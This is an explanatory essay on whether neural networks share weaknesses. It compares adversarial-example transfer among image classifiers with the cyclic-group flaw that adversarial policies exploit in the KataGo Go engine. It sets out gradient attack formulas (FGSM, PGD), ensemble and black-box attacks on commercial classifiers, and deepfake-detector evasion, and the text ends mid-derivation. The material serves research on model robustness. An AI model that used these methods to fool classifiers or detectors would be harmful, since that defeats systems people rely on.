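# Do neural networks share their weaknesses? Adversarial transfer between image classifiers and the cyclic-group flaw in Go engines

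## What is the argument from image classifiers to Go engines?

An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although a person would judge it correctly. The best-known examples are photographs with a faint layer of computed noise added. The photograph looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" and "dog", now puts it in the wrong class. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on data. Often the same altered photograph is also misclassified by classifiers that somebody else trained separately, and researchers then say that the adversarial example transfers.

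Programs that play the board game Go have a weakness that fits the same definition. In November 2022, researchers announced that they had trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go engine. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it does not play Go well. It wins because KataGo misjudges cyclic groups, which are connected groups of stones that close into a large ring around other stones. The same team's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that such groups seldom arise in human games but that a simple strategy reliably produces them.

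A discussion in February 2023 connected the two findings. It took place in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong forum post that explained the attack to readers who do not play Go. One commenter noted that the adversary had done badly against another engine, Leela Zero. To him or her, the result looked like "one particular AI having issues", and he or she doubted that it revealed much about Go itself. Tony Wang, the lead author of the attack, replied that the adversary had won a few games against Leela Zero and a third engine, ELF OpenGo, with the same ring trick. His teammate Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had also used the trick to beat Leela Zero by hand. Two Chinese engines seemed to misjudge ring positions as well, though the team had not yet confirmed it. Wang suggested that similar learning methods and networks might lead to similar rules of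 thumb, and so to the same vulnerabilities.

The commenter withdrew the objection and added that Wang's suggestion had reminded them of the image work, which suggests that "non-adversarially trained neural networks will tend to have the same failure modes". They also mentioned findings from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, that separately trained networks often learn similar things. Given both, they felt they should never have posted the objection.

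By that point Wang had already supplied direct evidence about the other engines, so nobody needed the image work to find out whether Leela Zero had the flaw. The remark makes a claim about expectations: someone who knew the image results, and knew about KataGo, should have expected the flaw elsewhere before testing anything. The comment compresses the reasoning into a sentence. Written out, it needs at least these steps:

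1. An adversarial example built on one image classifier often fools another classifier trained separately.
2. The reason is that classifiers with standard training (training on ordinary data only, without adversarial examples) share weaknesses.
3. This tendency belongs to networks with standard training in general and is not peculiar to images.
4. KataGo and the other strong Go engines rely on networks with standard training, and KataGo's network misjudges cyclic groups.
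5. So the networks in the other engines probably misjudge cyclic groups too.

Researchers can count how often adversarial images transfer between models, but they have to infer that the models share a weakness, and the image literature tends to make that inference quickly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) took the fact that many different models misclassify the same example as a sign of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, still treats high transfer as evidence of fundamental vulnerabilities rather than one model's quirks. But *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) also includes examples in which transfer does not occur. So even among image classifiers, the evidence supports little more than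 a tendency to share weaknesses.

The step from images to Go is the boldest of the five. An attacker makes an adversarial photograph by changing a very large number of pixel values in an ordinary one, each by a tiny amount. A full-size Go board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, so no point can be changed by a tiny amount. A large ring of stones is a rare kind of position rather than a common one with a little noise added.

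The evidence for a shared weakness also differs between the two fields. Attack transfer means that a particular attack works on a second model. A shared weakness means that both models misjudge the same kind of input, whether or not that attack works on both. Image researchers mostly observe attack transfer and infer a shared weakness from it. In Go, the adversary transferred poorly, and *Human games*, a page of game records from the attack team, mentions poor transfer even to other checkpoints (saved versions) of KataGo. The shared weakness showed up when people gave ring positions directly to other engines. One possible explanation, from a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, is that the engines misjudge the same final positions but differ in which of several almost equally good moves they prefer, so an adversary that has memorised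 one engine's preferences may never get another engine into those positions.

### How an attack on a classifier works

A classifier takes a picture x as a list of numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1, and returns a score for each class. The loss L(x, y) measures how bad those scores are when the correct class is y. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number that could change. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to find which way to move each weight to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the picture to raise the loss. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, calls gradients "a double-edged sword" because they are useful for both training and attacks.

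The attacker also has to keep the change small, or a person would see a different picture. The altered picture x' must satisfy ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget and the double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. The maximum norm allows every pixel value to change by up to ε. The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the summed squares, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) used the maximum norm with ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes, and ε = 0.062 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, these budgets are about 8 and 16 levels.

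Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The formula comes from treating the loss as a straight line near x, so that each pixel adds to the loss its own change times its own slope. The loss then rises most when every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises it, and the total increase is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has about 150,000 values, so many negligible increases can add up to a large one. Guo and colleagues show a photograph of a robin that a network called VGG-19 identifies with 98.23% confidence. After one such step, which changes no value by more than 4/255, the network names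 the wrong category.

The straight-line approximation gets worse with distance, so stronger attacks take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step length, and Π moves the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, one large network correctly classified 99.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures when they were unaltered, 56.3% after the one-step attack, and 1.2% after PGD with the same budget.

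Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the correct class to produce any wrong answer. A targeted attack is meant to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "frog", so it steps down the gradient of the loss for "frog" instead of up the gradient of the loss for the correct class.

All of this requires the model's weights, since the attacker needs them to compute the gradient. Transfer avoids this requirement by letting the attacker build the adversarial example on a source model whose weights are available, then try it on a separately trained receiving model. (Most papers say "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target of a targeted attack.) The two models can be very similar. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) includes a test between two Inception v3 models that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training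 examples.

The transfer rate from a source model S to a receiving model R is a plain proportion. Take m pictures that both models classify correctly, attack each of them on S, and count how many R now gets wrong:

transfer rate = (1/m) · Σₖ [R(x'ₖ) ≠ yₖ]

The bracket equals 1 when R's answer differs from the correct class yₖ and 0 otherwise. Because R classified every picture correctly before the alteration, its ordinary errors do not inflate the figure. Mahmood and colleagues count every attacked picture, even if the attack failed to fool S. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, count only the pictures that fooled S, which better matches the ordinary meaning of "adversarial example". The two methods give almost the same result when the attack nearly always fools S, but can differ a lot when the attack is weak.

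"Non-adversarially trained" in the LessWrong comment refers to standard training, which only lowers the average loss on ordinary labelled data. Adversarial training also uses adversarial examples labelled with their correct answers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave equal weight to the loss on each picture and the loss on a one-step adversarial version of it, which they recomputed as the network's weights changed.

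Convolutional networks and vision transformers come up constantly in this literature. A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, and each value in a layer depends only on a small neighbourhood in the layer below, so information from one corner needs many layers to reach the opposite one. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 or 32 pixels wide. Within a single layer, an operation called self-attention lets every patch use information from every other patch.

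### How Go and Go engines work

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. An empty intersection next to a group is called a liberty, and the opponent removes the whole group from the board by filling its last liberty.

An eye is an empty point, or a small empty area, that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is alive because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and can't legally play in either while the other is open. An eye is false if the stones around it aren't all connected and the opponent can capture some of them. When two opposing groups trap each other and neither has two eyes, they are in a capturing race, which the group with more liberties usually survives. Judging such a race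 requires counting liberties correctly and telling real eyes from false ones.

David Wu, who created KataGo, explained how it works in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy is a set of guesses at the most plausible next moves, and the value is an estimate of how likely each player is to win. A tree search then plays out the moves the policy rates most plausible, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and revises the first estimate accordingly. The number of positions the search examines before the engine moves is its number of visits, and more visits mean stronger play.

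KataGo learns by playing against itself. In each position, the search picks better moves than the network alone would, and the network then trains to predict those moves, which makes the next round of search stronger. DeepMind's AlphaZero introduced this method, and Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also use it. The engines are closely related but not identical. AlphaZero's original network was purely convolutional, while Wu gave KataGo's network extra parts that gather information from the whole board within one layer.

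Self-play is the Go counterpart of standard training, unless somebody adds games against an adversary or positions made to expose a flaw. An engine that learns by self-play faces an opponent in every game, but that opponent is the engine itself and has the same blind spots. If neither side ever sets out to build a ring, neither side loses by misjudging one. Wang noted in the LessWrong thread that some specialists regard the failure of naive self-play to produce unexploitable players as textbook material. KataGo's training run began to add ring positions only about two months before Wu described the change in the same thread.

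A ring position is an adversarial example in the full sense if a person reads it correctly and the network's value output is confidently wrong. Unlike a classifier, which answers once, an engine can search ahead from the position, discover that its stones are about to be captured, and change its estimate. A flaw in the network therefore makes the engine lose the game only if the search fails to uncover it in time. KataGo's search did fail, even when it examined ten million positions per move. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

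### What would count as the same failure?

"The same failure modes" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

**Same inputs.** Two models may go wrong on the same inputs. The transfer rate measures this for adversarial examples, and Mahmood and colleagues read a high rate as a shared vulnerability in just this sense. For ordinary errors the raw overlap misleads, because two accurate models agree on most pictures whatever they have in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this. If the models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have nothing to do with each other, they will be both right or both wrong on a share c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the inputs. With c_obs for the share actually observed, error consistency is

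κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of pictures. If they agree in this way on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The test in Go is to give several engines the same ring positions and see whether each one misjudges who is ahead.

Two models may also give the same wrong answer. Suppose an attack makes the source model label a picture of a cat "dog". If the receiving model also answers "dog", Waseda and colleagues call it a same mistake, and if it answers "frog", a different mistake. An untargeted attack succeeds in both cases, so the transfer rate counts them alike. With ten classes, agreement on the wrong one is informative. But if the value outputs of two Go engines are both wrong about who is winning, they must be wrong in the same direction, so their agreement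 adds nothing to the fact that both erred. The policy output covers hundreds of moves, so two engines can err on the same position and still choose different moves.

Finally, two models may fail for the same reason. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes transfer between classifiers to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in the data but that a very small change to the input can reverse. It argues that separately trained networks learn to use similar ones. Matching errors alone do not establish a common cause, however. Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that return identical lists by different procedures.

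The LessWrong inference depends most on what causes the flaw. Finding that four engines misjudge the same ring is not enough to expect the flaw in an untested fifth. That requires an explanation of why such networks develop the flaw, and the explanation must apply to the fifth engine too. Two engines could lose the same stones in the same position for different reasons. One might miscount the ring's liberties, while the other might mistake its real eyes for false ones. Teaching the first to count correctly would then do nothing for the second.

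## How often does an image that fools one classifier fool another?

Since 2013, researchers have measured how often adversarial images transfer between classifiers and have reported rates from about 1% to nearly 100%. Much of this variation arises because large changes to an image transfer better than small ones, images made using some models fool a given classifier far more often than images made using others, and papers define success differently.

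### Handwritten digits

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer. Their figures come from simple networks without convolutional layers and from MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. For each picture, they searched for roughly the smallest change that would fool the source model, then gave the altered pictures to the other models. The designs of two networks differed only in their hidden layers, those between input and output, which had 100 units each in one network and 200 in the other. Examples built on the wider network fooled the narrower one 20.3% of the time, but only 6.6% of those built on the narrower network fooled the wider one. Stronger random noise fooled neither. The transfer rate therefore depends on which model is the source and which is the receiver,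 and swapping them can triple it.

They then split the 60,000 training digits into two halves so that two networks could learn the task without sharing any training pictures. The source network below learned from one half. The strength of a change is its root mean square over the pixels, on a scale where black and white differ by 1.

| Receiving network | Errors after the smallest change that fools the source (about 0.06) | Errors after the same change, enlarged to 0.1 | Errors after random noise of 0.1 |
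|---|---|---|---|
| Different layer widths, same half of the data | 26.2% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Same layer widths, other half of the data | 5.9% | 43% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fooled the source network rarely fooled the network trained on the other half of the data. They raised its error rate by only about 4 percentage points, from 2.1% on unaltered test digits, while random noise of the same strength raised it to 2.4%. Larger changes raised the error rate to 43%, while equally strong noise still had almost no effect. The smallest change that fools the source network moves the image just past the boundary between two classes, so a network whose boundary is slightly further out will still classify it correctly. A larger change in the same direction moves the image past both networks' boundaries.

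Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, asked whether transfer is limited to neural networks. They trained five neural networks and five models of each of four older kinds of classifier on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits. Logistic regression adds up weighted pixel values, and a support vector machine uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by finding the most similar training pictures. The transfer rate was at least 49% between networks and above 94% between logistic regressions.

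Adversarial examples also transferred between different kinds of model. Those built on logistic regression fooled a support vector machine 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with examples built on other kinds of model succeeding between 0.82% and 38.27% of the time. Some of the low rates may be due to weak attacks, since the image changes in examples built on decision trees were on average about a tenth the size of the others.

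These rates were measured with a very large perturbation budget. In the tests between models of the same kind, ε was 0.3, which lets every pixel change by up to about 77 of the 255 brightness levels. A black-and-white digit is still readable after that, but researchers who attack photographs usually allow only 4 to 16 levels.

The researchers also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples, respectively. They had trained both classifiers themselves by uploading MNIST to the companies' automated training services. To attack each one, they sent it 100 digits and trained a local model on the labels it returned. They then moved each digit in a direction to which the local model was sensitive, requested labels for the new digits, and retrained the local model, repeating the process until they had used 800 queries. They used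 the finished local model to generate the adversarial examples, again with ε = 0.3. Amazon's classifier turned out to be a logistic regression.

This kind of attack shows that keeping a model's weights secret is a poor defence. It is weaker evidence about whether separately trained models share weaknesses, because the source model was trained to imitate the receiving model using that model's answers.

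### Photographs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer on ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. They downloaded five convolutional networks: three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16, and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. Untargeted attacks built on one network fooled a different one 61% to 95% of the time. Random noise fooled the networks much less often.

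Examples built on one ResNet fooled another 77% to 87% of the time. Examples built on VGG-16 fooled the ResNets about as often, 78% to 83% of the time, so a more closely related source was not always better. Examples built on GoogLeNet fooled the ResNets less often, 61% to 66% of the time.

The changes were large here too, with a root mean square of about 23 brightness levels. Under a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, a common choice in later work, that figure can't exceed 8. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2 levels, the attack still fooled the source model but transferred poorly. They also moved pictures along VGG-16's gradient until ResNet-152 failed too, which eventually worked for every picture, though the last ones needed changes of about 81 levels. Because transfer depends on the size of the change, a transfer rate is incomplete without it.

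Targeted attacks almost never transferred. They made the source model give the chosen wrong answer for every picture, but another network gave that answer at most 4% of the time. Part of the reason is that a targeted attack must produce one particular class, while an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong ones. Liu and colleagues also examined a flat slice through the space of possible images, centred on one photograph and running along VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. None of the five networks assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 classes within the slice. An attacker limited to such a slice will usually not find the chosen class there.

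Their remedy was to attack several source models at once, known as an ensemble. For a chosen wrong class t, the attack lowers

−log( ¼ · Σₖ pₖ(t | x′) )

where pₖ(t | x′) is the probability that source model k gives to class t for the altered picture x′, and the sum runs over four source models. The fifth network takes no part and serves as the receiving model. With this method, the receiving model gave the chosen answer 11% to 46% of the time. The highest figures came when it was a ResNet and two other ResNets were among the sources, so relatedness did seem to help here. Untargeted attacks on an ensemble fooled the fifth network on at least 94% of pictures, with smaller changes than before. A change that has to work on four networks at once can't depend much on the peculiarities of any one of them.

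Liu and colleagues sent adversarial pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data, design and list of labels they did not know. Unlike the tests on Amazon and Google, this one used a classifier that somebody else had trained for other purposes, and they built the attack without using its answers. Of the targeted examples built on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 2% received a label close to the target label. For examples built on an ensemble, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye which labels counted as close or irrelevant, and each figure rests on 100 pictures. These results are still better evidence of a weakness common to independently built systems than the higher rates on MNIST.

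Targeted transfer still takes more work than untargeted transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that includes a benchmark of 1,000 ImageNet images, gives untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted attacks 300. The benchmark normally builds its attacks on ResNet-50 and tests them on three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

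Liu and colleagues found high transfer rates among five convolutional networks, but they ran their tests before vision transformers existed. Mahmood and colleagues later carried out what they believed was the first large study of transfer between transformers and convolutional networks. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, summarize their results as strong transfer within each family and weak transfer between them. Liu's rates are therefore a poor guide to transfer between models that process images differently. Image attacks have also generally transferred less well between vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists multimodal systems among its more challenging tests.

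### Sixty deepfake detectors

Two networks downloaded from the web usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why an attack did or didn't transfer between them. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) avoided this problem by training a detector for every combination of network design, pretraining and training data. A deepfake detector classifies pictures of faces as authentic or manipulated. The researchers used six network designs, three convolutional and three transformers. Each network was first trained (pretrained) either to classify ImageNet photographs or to recognise faces, and then trained on one of five sets of manipulated pictures: swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all of these together. This produced 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of a source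 model and a different receiving model.

For each detector, two attacks altered the same 2,000 manipulated pictures, with ε = 8/255, to make the detector call them authentic. One was AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several methods, and the other was a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that searches for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescalings and added noise. On the source model, AutoAttack succeeded 99.78% of the time on average and the Carlini–Wagner attack 99.96%. On a different detector, the average transfer rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Since there are only two classes, any wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted, so the low transfer rates aren't due to the difficulty of hitting one class among a thousand.

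To find out what helps an attack transfer, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers that shared one factor with pairs that did not, holding the other measured factors fixed. The table gives the average gain from sharing each factor, in percentage points.

| What the source and receiving model share | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
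| Set of manipulated training pictures | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Only the broad family (both convolutional or both transformers) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight gains are statistically significant, but the best predictor depends on the attack. Network design is the best predictor for AutoAttack, by a wide margin, and pretraining is the best for the Carlini–Wagner attack, closely followed by the training pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had asked what happens when two networks learn from different pictures. In these results, that difference matters a little or a lot depending on how the attacker searches. Belonging to the same broad family gives a gain of 3.73 points, which is small next to the others but considerable against an average of 7.21%. This gain is in the same direction as the result of Mahmood and colleagues.

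The strong effect of pretraining also makes it harder to call two models "separately trained". Two teams may train their detectors independently but start from the same public weights. Their models then share part of their training, so an attack that transfers between them is weaker evidence that independent training leads to the same weakness.

Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much the rates vary between training runs of the same detector. Many of the detectors were also mediocre outside their speciality. On a mixed test, their average score for ranking manipulated pictures above authentic ones was 75.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The ranking of ingredients may differ for more accurate classifiers.

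The study's other main result is that averages can make a detector look much safer than it is. For each picture, the researchers checked whether any of the available sources and attacks produced a version that fooled the receiving model. With all 59 other detectors as sources, at least one version succeeded for 96.37% of pictures on average. The figure was still 64.48% after they excluded every source that had the receiving model's network design or had been trained on all of its manipulated training pictures, which left 30 to 40 sources for each receiving model. Both figures are upper bounds on a real attacker's success, since the attacker would have to find out which version worked.

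Somebody defending a system has good reason to distrust a low average transfer rate, because a weak result from one source model may only mean that the tester picked an unsuitable source. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, therefore propose testing each system with at least one source model that resembles it and one that does not. They would judge resemblance by comparing the networks' internal activity on the same inputs, but they report no experiments with the procedure. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) avoids relying on a single source by using 18 source models, six of them with defences, in a study of 190 models and nine attacks.

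The best-of-many figure is much less useful for judging whether two models share a weakness. If each of 59 sources had an independent 7.21% chance of fooling the receiving model on a given picture, at least one would succeed on 1 − (1 − 0.0721)⁵⁹ of the pictures, or about 99%. The actual figure for AutoAttack was 91.90%. A model can therefore be fooled by at least one altered version of almost every picture without having much in common with any particular source. For someone who knows of a flaw in one model and wants to know whether one other model shares it, the relevant rates are those for the average pair, which were 7% and 20%.

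### Handcrafted features

Mamede and colleagues varied the kind of neural network, whereas Hsain and colleagues tried classifiers that do not learn their own features. They made adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 pictures by attacking VGG16. The receiving models first reduced each picture to a histogram of oriented gradients. This fixed procedure divides the picture into small cells and records how strongly edges run in each direction in each cell. An older kind of classifier or a small neural network then classified the picture from that summary alone. The researchers expected that such a coarse summary might discard the fine noise of an adversarial example.

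It did not. After a one-step attack with ε = 4/255, the classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their accuracy, depending on the classifier and the settings of the recipe. AlexNet, an ordinary convolutional network, lost 14.4%. These are relative losses, calculated as

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

A relative loss in accuracy is never larger than the transfer rate over images the receiving model first got right, because the loss counts each image the attack happens to correct against one it makes the model get wrong.

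Hsain and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification systems, but their experiment does not support so broad a claim. They appear to have measured accuracy on the same pictures they used to train the classifiers. One classifier, a kernel support vector machine (a version that can draw curved boundaries), got 74.3% of those pictures right, but only 33.4% in cross-validation, which tests a model on pictures held back from training. After the attack its accuracy was 31.0%, about the same as on unfamiliar pictures. Much of the apparent damage may therefore be lost memorisation, because the altered pictures no longer match the ones the classifier had stored. The 59.1% loss comes from the same kind of classifier under another setting.

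The linear support vector machine gives cleaner evidence, because it had memorised almost nothing. It scored 42.0% on the training pictures and 41.3% in cross-validation, and the attack cut its accuracy to 27.4%, a relative loss of about 35%. With ε doubled to 8/255, the kernel version fell to 13.2%, also far below its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. So the attack probably does transfer to handcrafted features to some extent. But Hsain and colleagues report no comparison with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the loss any equally strong disturbance of the edges would have caused.

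They also found that the attack that worked better on the source model transferred worse. PGD, which takes many short steps, cut the accuracy of the source model, VGG16, to about 1%, compared with about 18% for the one-step attack. But the one-step attack did more harm in all 32 combinations of older classifier and settings. It also did more harm to AlexNet, which kept 77% accuracy under the one-step attack and 83% under PGD. Hsain and colleagues suspect that repeated steps fit the change to details that only the source model has. Another possible reason is that the two attacks differ in total strength despite having the same budget, because the one-step attack normally moves every pixel by the full ε, while PGD can move many pixels by less.

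### How the counting changes the figure

Researchers can report very different transfer rates for the same two models, depending on the attack they choose and the pictures they count. In an invented example, classifier A labels 1,000 pictures correctly, and classifier B gets 800 of them right. A weak attack built using A fools A on 300 of the pictures. B now gets 160 of the 800 it had right wrong, and still gets the other 200 wrong.

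| Attack built on A | What counts as success | Pictures counted | Successes | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, untargeted | B is wrong | All 1,000 | 360 | 36% |
| Weak, untargeted | B is wrong | The 800 that B first got right | 160 | 20% |
| Weak, untargeted | B is wrong | The 240 of those 800 on which the attack fooled A | 144 | 60% |
| Strong, untargeted | B is wrong | The 800 that B first got right | 560 | 70% |
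| Strong, targeted | B gives the chosen wrong answer | The 800 that B first got right | 16 | 2% |

A and B are the same in every row, so someone could quote 70% to argue that the two classifiers fail together, or 2% to argue that they don't.

The counting method in the top row is common. Guo and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the same denominator for its fooling rate. This is harmless if the receiving model classifies nearly all the unaltered pictures correctly, or if the researchers first remove the ones it gets wrong, as Liu and colleagues did. Otherwise, it can count the model's ordinary errors as transfer. In one test by Szegedy and colleagues, a simple linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the adversarial examples from a small neural network. It also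 misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training pictures, so the attack had not measurably increased its errors.

In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) attack classifiers by adding the output of one small filter to each picture. The filter is a three-by-three grid of numbers that recalculates every pixel from its neighbours. They adjust the nine numbers on a set of pictures to mislead a particular network, and the same filter then works on new pictures. The attack changed the answers of three ImageNet networks on 30% to 80% of pictures. These figures include every change of answer, even from a wrong class to the right one. Warnecke and Rieck report that the filters transfer well between networks.

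They point out that a filter made of nine numbers can hold hardly any information specific to one model. The filter resembles the edge-finding filters in photo software, and it mostly disturbs the places where brightness changes sharply. If it also fools a second network, that may show only that both networks rely on edges, as almost any image classifier must.

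## Why would two classifiers be weak in the same directions?

A picture with n pixel values is a point in a space with n dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, and the surfaces where regions of different classes meet are its decision boundaries. An attack moves the point until it crosses a boundary. The resulting adversarial example transfers if the same move also crosses a boundary of the receiving model. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) gives a proof of this, though it follows almost directly from the definitions. It is harder to explain why two networks that started from different random weights should have nearby boundaries in the same directions, when even a small colour picture can be changed in thousands of directions.

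### Networks that behave almost linearly

Researchers initially attributed adversarial examples to extreme non-linearity and overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that these might explain one network's errors, but not why differently built networks mislabel the same picture and often choose the same wrong class. They proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

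A linear classifier's score is w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Small changes to many pixels can therefore add up to a large change in the score. Designers build modern networks, which are not linear overall, from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. One common part, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0.

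The one-step attack is exact only for a linear model, so its success against networks supports this account. With ε = 0.25, it fooled a maxout network on 89.4% of MNIST digits. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. As Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit further in the direction of the attack, the network's class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε.

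Their explanation of transfer has two parts. First, any sufficiently long step that goes partly along a model's gradient will raise its loss, so an attack does not have to hit a precise point. Second, networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier's weights are similar across different samples of the data, so the directions that fool it are similar too.

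To test the second part, Goodfellow and colleagues gave adversarial digits built on the maxout network to two simpler models: softmax regression, which is linear apart from a final step that turns scores into probabilities, and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near certain stored points. When both the maxout network and the simpler model were wrong, softmax regression gave the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. The gap fits the linear account. But even 54.3% is high when there are nine wrong classes, and some of the agreement may come from the digits themselves, since a spoiled 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. They claim only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

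*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the premise more strictly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions. The paper found that a picture and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the line between them than along a line in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, and the strict version is wrong. But the slope may change only a little from one region to the next, and transfer needs only a direction that keeps raising the loss, even at an uneven rate.

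### Two linear classifiers

Suppose two linear classifiers have weight vectors w₁ and w₂, both of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is ρ = w₁·w₂. A picture lies on the correct side of both boundaries, at a distance of 0.5 from each. The shortest attack on the first classifier goes straight at its boundary:

x′ = x − εw₁

This step moves the picture closer to the second classifier's boundary by ε(w₁·w₂) = ερ. It fools the first classifier once ε exceeds 0.5, but the second only once ε exceeds 0.5/ρ.

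| Cosine ρ | Angle between the weight vectors | Step needed to fool the second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 78° | 2.5 |
| 0.014 | 89° | about 35 |

Chance similarity cannot explain transfer. The last row shows what chance would produce. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has an average size of about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.014 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. A step of 35 is longer than the typical distance between two pictures of pure random noise, which is about 23 when values lie between 0 and 1. Half of all random pairs also have a negative cosine, in which case the step leads away from the second boundary.

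The example also answers an objection to explaining transfer by similar boundaries. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* points out that transfer rates change when the source and receiving models swap roles, although similarity is the same in both directions. In the example, an attack on the first classifier transfers when ε exceeds d₂/ρ, where d₂ is the distance to the second boundary. After the swap, ε must exceed d₁/ρ, so the threshold can differ even though the cosine ρ is the same.

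### How many directions do two networks share?

Tramèr and colleagues measured how many separate directions fool a network, and how many of those also fool another. For each MNIST digit, they looked for steps of length 5 that were all at right angles to one another and that each raised the source network's loss by at least some amount γ. If g is the gradient, a step at angle θ to it raises the loss by about 5‖g‖cos θ. Each step therefore needs a cosine of at least

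α = γ / (5‖g‖)

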